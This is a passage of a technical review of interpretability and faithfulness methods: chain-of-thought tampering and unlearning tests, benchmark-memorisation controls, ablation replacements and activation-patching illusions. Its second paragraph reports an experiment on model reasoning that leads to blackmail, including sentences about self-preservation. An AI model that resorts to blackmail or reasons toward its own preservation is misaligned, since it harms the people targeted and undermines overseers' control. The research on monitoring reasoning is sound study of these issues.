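Models could react to the tampering itself if they recognise it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could tell that their reasoning had been altered, after warning them that it might have been. Even when the second half was missing, the models mostly did no better than chance on two of three benchmarks. When told that a step had been deleted or paraphrased, they found the place less than 10% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 89.5% for an irrelevant sentence. These results make deliberate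 reactions to most edits unlikely in these models, but an edit can still affect an answer when the model can't report anything odd. The team could not test the leading proprietary models because outsiders can't write the start of their reasoning.

Macar and colleagues also measured how often a deleted idea comes back. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and removed the idea again wherever it reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind. After a single deletion, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important. When the team compared only runs in which the idea never returned, sentences that made plans looked more important than the others, and those about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome.

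This correction introduces its own bias because it selects runs by what happens after the deletion. A run in which no plan for blackmail appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the deleted sentence did, so the correction probably inflates the importance of planning sentences. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, since this selection would be more likely to create an effect than to hide one.

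Some influences are spread across too much of the text for any single deletion to reveal. The same team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that never mentioned it. Then they deleted the hint and gave the model the opening sentences of that reasoning. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint's influence therefore remained in the reasoning after the hint was deleted from the prompt.

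### Unlearning a step instead of deleting it

Deleting a sentence from a prompt leaves the knowledge behind it in the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove it from there:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question both directly and after writing out its reasoning. The team scores only questions on which the two answers agree.
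2. They split the reasoning into sentences.
3. For each sentence, they fine-tune the original model to make the sentence's main words less probable, while limiting changes on sentences from other questions.
4. They ask the fine-tuned model the same question, without written reasoning.
5. If unlearning any one of the sentences changes the answer, they count the reasoning as faithful.

Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on four question sets. Unlearning changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. Inserting mistakes changed between 16% and 65%, and changed fewer answers than unlearning in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and set. They take this as a sign that editing prompts can underestimate faithfulness.

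Since the prompt stays the same, odd text and leftover steps are no longer a problem. But fine-tuning can damage unrelated abilities. To check for this, the team measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad benchmark, and found that it hardly changed. They also asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and on average 95–99.5% of the answers stayed the same.

These other questions work much like a sham control, because unlearning a step towards one answer should not affect unrelated answers. Unlearning a single step changed the answer to its own question 8–32% of the time, depending on the combination, and the answers to other questions only 0.5–5% of the time. In every combination, the answer to the step's own question changed at least three times as often as the others, so general damage probably doesn't explain most of the effect. But the rate for other questions may be somewhat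 too low, because it averages all five rounds of unlearning, including the gentle early ones.

The figures for whole questions are less reliable than the rates for single steps, because each question gets about eight attempts and counts as changed if any of them changes the answer. Unlearning steps from Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, changed an average of 4.3% of unrelated answers. If such changes were independent, about 31% of questions would change at least once by accident, and the observed figure was also 31%. Accidental changes probably cluster on questions where the model was already unsure, so the true accidental rate is likely below 31%.

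Tutek and colleagues also found that stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of about 0.93, and they interpret this as evidence of faithfulness. But stronger unlearning also changed more unrelated answers. In a trial with Llama-3-8B on 30 StrategyQA questions, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the share of questions with changed answers from 33% to 97% and lowered the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 95% to 60%.

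Fine-tuning a model against a reasoning step may also make it avoid the answer, because reasoning often includes the answer it supports. For example, a model fine-tuned against "so the metal must be copper" may avoid copper, whether or not it had used that sentence to reach its answer. Testing the model on unrelated questions would not reveal this side effect. A closer sham control would unlearn a sentence that mentions copper without supporting it as the answer.

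The test also measures something different from Lanham's. The model gives its final answer without writing anything first, so a changed answer suggests that the original depended on knowledge like that in the sentence, but doesn't show that the model used the sentence when it had written it down. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer.

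Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, found further evidence that these tests measure different things. They trained three small models to do well on one test and checked their scores on the others. Training on one prompt edit raised scores on the other prompt edits in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, whereas it should raise them consistently if all the edits measured a single property. Training on the unlearning test more reliably improved scores on tests of the written reasoning, in 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25.

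### "None of the other answers"

A model may do well on a public benchmark because it saw the questions in training. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasoning from recall with 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark. They replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers", and a clinician checked whether the new answer was correct. The final test used 68 questions.

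All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning.

But the substitution also changes the task, because a model that could have chosen an answer it recognises as good must now reject every option except "none", including treatments that are second best but defensible. The clinician's check removed 32 questions, presumably because "none" was not clearly right, which suggests how often the substitution can spoil a medical question.

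Models may also avoid the new option. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that they choose whichever option seems least wrong. In that paper, all the models except two versions of GPT-4o scored at most 48.5% when "None of the above" was correct. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), a similar substitution lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 28.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 57.7%. Much of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the format, although fine-tuning could also have taught the models to pick "none" more often.

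A good control makes the same substitution in questions that the models can't have memorised. The drop in accuracy on those questions estimates P, the effect of the harder format, and any extra drop on public questions could reflect lost recall. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) had already reported this comparison when Bedi and colleagues published their study, which cites it but has no such control. The comparison used MMLU, which is public, and UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public, each in its original language and in a professional translation. The table shows the average loss as a percentage of each model's original accuracy.

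| Question set | Original language | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (public) | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| UNED-Access 2024 (never public) | 49.8% | 50.2% |

Most of the loss therefore occurs even when the models can't have seen the questions. If the comparison between the original versions is taken at face value, recall accounts for only about 7 of the 57 points. The gap varies by model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 53% on MMLU but only 30% on the unpublished questions. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the gap doesn't reflect memorisation alone.

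Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models rely heavily on memory. They write that models lose more accuracy in the original language, where the exact wording is more likely to be familiar. But their averages show slightly larger losses in translation for both sets. Some scores also suggest that models avoid the option itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on English MMLU, below the 25% that a model that merely lacked the knowledge would get by guessing.

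A tighter control would use public and unpublished questions matched for subject and difficulty. *BenchMarker* (2026) has a tool that could help find such questions. It searches the web for a question with its answer, and a language model judges whether the results contain both. However, a question that isn't online now could still have been in the training data.

Bedi's altered questions also can't show how often models choose "none" when it is wrong, because it is always the right answer. A model that always chose it would score 100%. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) avoids this by deleting the correct answers to only some of the questions and allowing "none" for all of them. It keeps the number of options fixed so that the number doesn't reveal which questions were altered. It then counts both false answers and false abstentions, which distinguishes a model that can detect a missing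 answer from one that tends to choose "none" regardless.

### Withholding the image

Recall may also partly explain why models in the *Mirage* experiments did so well without images. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns or seen some of its questions. This wasn't visible in the models' reasoning, because their descriptions of absent images looked just like those of real ones.

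*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* has the strongest controls among the recent studies of withheld images. Researchers asked each question with the right image, with a blank one, and with a real image of the right kind that didn't belong to the question. The mismatched image is the most important control because a model might respond to a blank image just because it is unusual. A mismatched chest X-ray looks ordinary but still lacks the evidence needed to answer the question.

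The study also used a judge model to compare each response with a caption of the image the tested model had seen, rather than relying on accuracy, which a lucky guess can raise. The researchers validated the judge against 420 blind human labels. On a held-out test of 1,000 question groups from ten domains, the models gave unsupported visual answers to 45–88% of the questions with blank or wrong images. Training them to decline lowered this to 3–18%. The remaining failures involved wrong images. The training also made the models refuse some questions that came with the right image.

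These controls show whether a model claims to see what isn't there, but not how much an ordinary benchmark score depends on the images. A wrong image removes evidence and can also point to a wrong answer, so researchers who used one to measure a loss of accuracy could overestimate how much accuracy depends on the right image.

A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image when it had one. It may have read a fracture from the X-ray the first time and guessed "fracture" from the question the second time. The output alone can't show whether a model used the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison only as a behavioural proxy.

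## What should replace a component that is switched off?

Every ablation replaces a component's output with another value, because later layers still need a number in its place. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the new value.

Let A(x) be the component's normal output for the input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output for x when a researcher sets the component to a. The intact model computes M(x, A(x)). Researchers use four main replacements:

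| Ablation | Ablated output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | What if the component contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean | M(x, E[A(X′)]) | What if it gave the same average output for every input? |
| Resample | M(x, A(X′)) | What if it responded to some other input? |
| Optimal | M(x, a*) | How well could the rest of the model do with one fixed value in its place? |

Here X′ is a random input chosen independently of x, and E is the average over such inputs. The optimal constant a* is the value that keeps the ablated outputs closest to the intact ones on average:

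$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E\big[\text{loss}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X,A(X))\big)\big]$$

### A small example

Suppose that a model's output is c + A, where c is fixed and A is the component's output. Across inputs, A has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated output and the intact one. If a constant a replaces A, then c cancels out and the average loss is

$$E[(a - A)^2] = (a-5)^2 + 1$$

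- Zero ablation sets a to 0 and costs 25 + 1 = 26.
- Mean ablation sets a to 5 and costs 0 + 1 = 1.
- Resampling replaces A with an independent draw from the same distribution. The difference between two such draws has a variance of 1 + 1, so the cost is 2.
- Optimal ablation uses the a that makes the formula smallest. This is 5, so the cost is again 1.

The component is the same in all four cases, so the differences come from the replacement. Any constant replacement raises the loss by at least 1, because a constant can't follow the changes in A from one input to the next. Zero ablation adds a further 25 by shifting the average output, and resampling adds a further 1 because the replacement varies with the wrong input. The 25 is a side effect if we want to know what A conveys about the input, but not if we want to know everything A contributes, including its constant part.

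The mean is the best constant here because the output is linear in A. In a nonlinear network, the mean can be a bad choice. Suppose the output is A², and A is −1 for half of the inputs and +1 for the other half. The intact output is always 1. But the mean of A is 0, which the component never produces, so mean ablation changes the output to 0. This makes the component seem important, although its variation doesn't affect the output. Resampling leaves the output at 1 because it only inserts −1 or +1.

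Real activations can have the same problem. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used mean ablation on activations that encode whether an answer is right. It warns that the average of these activations doesn't encode medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre".

### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They ask how well a model could have done on a task without the component, and they require that the replacement carry no information about the current input, a condition they call total ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition. Adding random noise to the component's output doesn't, because some of the original value remains. Counterfactual ablation doesn't either, because it uses the component's output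 for a matched input that shares most of its words with the original, such as the same sentence with different names.

If two replacements both remove all information about the input but one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from the lost information. Li and Janson conclude that the right measure of a component's importance is the smallest damage that any total ablation can do. Some constant always achieves this minimum, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each value it might take, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it.

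Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from misleading values "spoofing". They measure damage by KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier merely loses the information, it should give each label a probability of 50%, and the damage is log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the damage is infinite.

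The inserted value in this example is one that the component often produces, so using realistic values doesn't prevent spoofing. A realistic value can also conflict with the values of other components. Li and Janson point out that the values inside a network nearly determine one another, so changing almost any of them creates a combination that the network has never encountered. (Such a combination may even activate pathways that are normally inactive.)

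The best constant doesn't entirely remove spoofing, because every available value might give later layers some misleading information. One could train the model with dropout, which sets random components to zero, so that zero comes to signal missing information. But this produces a different model, as retraining on masked images did. Li and Janson add that dropout encourages the model to spread the same work across many components, which makes the model harder to analyse.

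### How much the methods differ

Li and Janson compared the methods on the language model GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. The model must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name (John). They ablated 156 components one at a time. These were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

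| Ablation | Average damage | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was avoidable. Zeroing also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its closely matched inputs limit spoofing. The ranking from optimal ablation agreed best with the counterfactual ranking.

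The study also looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network thought to perform a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. When they kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections and compared the best circuit for each method, optimal ablation did 32% less damage than counterfactual ablation, 62% less than mean ablation, and 88% less than resampling. Small circuits may therefore explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

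Another explanation is that the tuned constants perform part of the task themselves. To check, Li and Janson tuned constants for random circuits of 400–500 connections. The average damage was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by their search, so the constants can't do the task alone. But random circuits did even worse under mean ablation (4.53) and resampling (6.53). Some of the improvement from tuning may come from reduced spoofing, and some from constants that favour answers typical of the task. A constant doesn't depend on which sentence the model is reading, but it can still make the model more likely to predict a name as the next word.

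Li and Janson then studied factual recall using causal tracing. In this method, researchers give a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and corrupt the words that name the subject, usually with random noise. They then restore the original output of a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant in the larger model GPT-2 XL, restoring five attention layers at a time at the last word. The measured recovery was concentrated in fewer layers than with noise. Peak recovery rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average for groups centred on layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

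The higher peak may partly result from the method, because Li and Janson chose each constant to make the restoration work as well as possible. But that choice doesn't explain why the middle layers scored lower, so the sharper contrast is probably real.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Choosing a replacement is only one of the decisions in testing a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two made the same choices.

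They then retested a well-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. Its faithfulness score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that remains when everything outside the circuit is switched off. The original study reported 87%, but other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the preference was stronger in the circuit alone than in the whole model. The average also hid large differences between prompts, a few of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

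Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and the mean ablation scores rose when the team averaged over more prompts. A forum post about the paper, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, suggests that an average over a few prompts still points towards particular wrong names, while a larger average removes the information. The difference is clearer in another test, where the model Pythia 2.8B had to say which of three sports an athlete plays. When the team replaced everything with means, the model got about 33% right, the rate expected from guessing. When they resampled, it got 0%, because the new values always came from an athlete in a different sport.

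Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer built to run a specific program, so the right answer is known. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every string. Resampling leaves this information intact and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zeroing destroys it and makes the connection seem essential. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling, but judged them against the circuit needed under zeroing, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit needed under resampling, and had them all work on single connections, all three found it perfectly.

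They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what picks the right name.

A commenter on the post objected that mean ablation is undefined until someone names the dataset. A mean over ordinary web text would also remove the signal that a name should come next, so it should work as well as zero ablation. The post's author agreed that the wording was imprecise. In the small example above, suppose A averages 5 on the task's prompts but 2 on web text. The web-text mean would then give a loss of (2 − 5)² + 1 = 10 instead of 1.

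The commenter also argued that there is a correct ablation for any clear enough question, and that mean ablation and single resampling both approximate the model's average output over many resampled values with less compute. In a linear model, that average equals the output of mean ablation. In the A² example, the average output is 1, but mean ablation gives 0.

Many disagreements between methods are about what to hold constant, but deciding that doesn't guarantee a result that is easy to interpret. Setting a component's output to zero is the obvious way to find out what a model does without any contribution from it, yet the result still includes the later layers' reaction to an unfamiliar value.

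The choice of replacement also matters when researchers rank methods for finding circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, compared circuits found with counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation. For one method on indirect object identification in GPT-2, the distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation, where 0 is perfect and a random circuit scored 0.75. This isn't good evidence against optimal ablation, for two reasons. The benchmark also used counterfactual ablation to score the circuits, which favours circuits found the same way, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. And to save computation, they didn't tune the optimal constants together with the circuit, which Li and Janson had done.

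### When the verdict depends on the replacement

Some vision transformers have extra tokens called registers, which don't represent any part of the image but give the network somewhere to store general information. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested whether these networks need what the registers contain. In the smaller DINOv3 model, zeroing the registers lowered image classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their mean values, matched random noise or registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0–62.1%.

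Mild replacements like these can still reveal dependence. When Parodi and colleagues applied mean ablation to the token that summarises the image, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The network evidently needs plausible values in the registers, but for this task they don't have to be the values for that particular image. Similarly, the area after the songbird nucleus Nif needed Nif's background activity even though it carried no information about the song.

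The choice of replacement can reverse the direction of an effect. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* describes a search in the language model Gemma-2-2B for the attention head behind an internal feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head weakened the feature by 57%, but mean ablation of the same head strengthened it by 7%. The author had already drafted an account of a circuit based on the zeroing result. This was a small study of one layer in one model. The mean ablation result also doesn't prove that the head is irrelevant, because other heads may have compensated.

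In other cases the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for maths word problems. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 40.6 points and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, a difference well within the variation between samples of questions. Such agreement makes it less likely that the loss is specific to zeroing, although both replacements could still cause some general disruption.

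Zeroing doesn't always make the target look more important than other replacements do. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept the components of a circuit and replaced all the others. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 3% with resampled values. The paper attributes the higher rate with zeros to the removal of components outside the circuit that normally suppress the predicted word. Without them, the circuit can favour the word more strongly than the intact model does.

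## Can an intervention create the mechanism it seems to reveal?

Researchers also use resampling with a chosen input instead of a random one, under the name activation patching, to find out where a model keeps a piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To test whether a component carries the location, researchers:

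1. run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the component's activation;
2. run it on the Colosseum sentence with the saved activation in place of the component's own;
3. check whether the model now answers "Paris".

An activation usually carries many things at once, so researchers often copy only part of it. To patch along a direction v (with length one), they replace the activation h_B with

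$$h' = h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

This is the earlier formula for ablating a direction, with h_A in place of the average activation. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) uses an optimiser to adjust v until the patch makes the model give the answers a hypothesis predicts. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

Li and Janson's warning about unfamiliar combinations applies here too, because the patched activation comes partly from one run and partly from another. If later layers produce the predicted answer through a computation they don't normally perform, the researcher will credit the model with a mechanism that the patch created. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such unfamiliar activations are and when they matter.

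### Mixing two natural activations

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that those of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two natural activations, c + u and c + w, and build a third with the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. Its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{u_1^2 + w_2^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

because neither coordinate can exceed r. The limit is reachable. If u = (r, 0) and w = (0, r), both activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the mixture is at (r, r), about 41% further out than any natural activation.

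In a disc, the coordinates constrain each other, so an activation at the far right must be at middle height. Patching can break this constraint because it mixes coordinates from different activations. Grant and colleagues prove that every possible mixture stays inside the natural region only if the coordinates can vary independently. A convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, meets this condition only if it is a box lined up with the axes.

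Real activations have no sharp boundary, so Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into a few features and rebuilds it. Researchers insert the rebuilt version.
- They tested DAS in a variant that also learns how many directions to patch.

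The team compared the altered activations with the natural ones they were meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced larger distances than comparing natural activations with each other did, even though earlier studies had reported high accuracy for such patches. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their findings wrong. A larger distance means the activations are unusual, but it doesn't show that later layers treat them differently.

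### A class that flips for the wrong reason

A small worked example of theirs shows how an unusual activation can mislead. A layer receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units. Each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU):

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. They average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each class-B input.

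| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

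The patch turns both class-B inputs into class A, which gives it a perfect score. In case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour under an intervention.

They write that the patch crosses the decision boundary only through such a pathway. That is true of case 1, but case 2 flips through unit 1, which the first natural class-A input also activates. The case 2 flip still isn't quite natural, because the first two coordinates bring unit 1 exactly to its threshold and the entire 0.25 above it comes from h₄, which is zero in both class-A inputs. An audit that looked for newly active units would catch case 1 but miss case 2.

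They also check this by moving each patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. The flip disappears, which they take to confirm that the unnatural part caused it. But both activations end up at (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A. As with mean ablation, an average of natural values need not be a natural value, and the network gives this one a score of zero. Even a patch that hit the centre of class A exactly would therefore fail the check.

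### Changes that stay hidden until the context changes

A patch can also look harmless in every context a researcher tries and change behaviour in another. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value k from elsewhere in the network. The highest of three scores now decides the class, and the first wins a tie:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3
- B: always 0.25
- C: unit 3 + k − 1

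For the patched input in case 1, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B tie at 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5. The network answers A when k is below 0.75, so the patch seems to work, but it answers C when k is above 0.75. Natural inputs produce C only when k exceeds 1.25, so between 0.75 and 1.25 the patch causes an answer that neither class would normally get. Testing only contexts with a low k would miss this.

Researchers can't test a patch in every context in a real model. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patch moves activations from natural ones and testing it in varied contexts.

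### When an unnatural activation is harmless

Some unusual activations can't affect the result because later layers ignore what is unusual about them. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds an unnatural part n with Wn = 0. Then

$$W(h+n) = Wh + Wn = Wh$$

and the next layer's result is the same as without n. The directions with this property form the null space of W.

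Whether n is harmless still depends on the claim. It can't undermine a claim about the layer's total output. But n can change the individual products that add up to that total, as long as the changes cancel, so a claim about what one weight contributes could be wrong. To test a claim that a direction has no effect, a researcher has to push activations along it, even if the resulting activations are unnatural.

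Harmless divergence can also occur outside the null space. Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of a coordinate. Replacing a large positive value with a small positive one may create a combination of coordinate values the model has never produced, but the output stays the same. This would be a problem for a claim about how the coordinate normally varies with the others, but not for the claim that it controls the output.

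Grant and colleagues suggest an approximate test for whether the unnatural part of a patched activation is harmless. Researchers estimate the natural region from the activation's nearest natural neighbours, isolate the part that lies outside that region, and add this part to many natural activations. If no output changes, they treat the part as harmless. The test can't detect a change that appears only in contexts they left out.

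### The subspace illusion

A patch can give a misleading result even when half of its direction lies in the null space. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. The third unit therefore carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

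Suppose the input is 5 in one run, with activations (5, 0, 5), and 1 in another, with activations (1, 0, 1). Patching from the first run into the second, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the second run's activations to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant, and they call the apparent success of their combination an interpretability illusion.

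They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task, where the model relies on the order of the two names. They used DAS to search for a direction that carries this order, so that a patch from a sentence with the names swapped would make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched inside an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name the patch removed on average. Above 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

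| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP block, the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, while copying the whole activation, which contains everything the block knows about the order, slightly strengthens it. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means ignored by three attention heads known to use this information, because no direction there is ignored by everything downstream.)

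The MLP block has plenty of room for such directions because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. A block with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch doesn't show that a block has learned anything about them.

### The reply

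Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that overlap with the null space is a normal result of geometry, because inputs make activations vary in many directions, and those directions need not be the ones that later layers use.

They support this with the copying network. Its third unit is supposed to be the faithful direction, but part of this direction also lies in the null space. When they removed that part and patched from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8, so the direction kept 20% of its effect. By Makelov's test, the faithful direction would be an illusion as well.

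This calculation depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues patch with it at its original length of about 0.45, while Makelov's code first rescales it to length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but with the rescaled direction the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so nothing is lost. Their broader doubt about the test holds up for a different reason. Removing the disconnected part from the illusory direction leaves exactly the same remainder, which also keeps its full effect, so in this network the test gives the same result for both directions. Makelov and colleagues say that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

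Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 in their reply. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They warn that the percentage in the table can be large when almost nothing has changed. For example, a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as about 50%. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Halving that preference on the measure's logarithmic scale would leave it at roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component seldom changes the answer alone, but that three with this effect would together.

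In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object that training may have produced a direction that only returns the other answer in the pair. This objection weakens the factual experiment considerably, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates.

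The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patches changed the answer in about 4% of cases in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. The teams disagree about what it proves when patching a direction changes the answer. GPT-2 does respond to the MLP direction, but this isn't enough to show that it normally uses this block to pass on the order of names. The −8% for the whole activation is evidence against that claim and doesn't depend on the disputed split.

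### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. Copying a whole activation from one run to another involves no training, so it shows the effect of the model's own activation. A learned direction is only part of that activation, so if it has a larger effect than the whole activation, the excess needs an explanation.

They show that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Suppose that two inputs differ only in the first of two coordinates, by 1, and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 0. Patching along one diagonal between the coordinates changes it by +½, and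 patching along the other changes it by −½. An optimiser that maximises the effect will choose the first diagonal, which has the same structure as Makelov's illusion.

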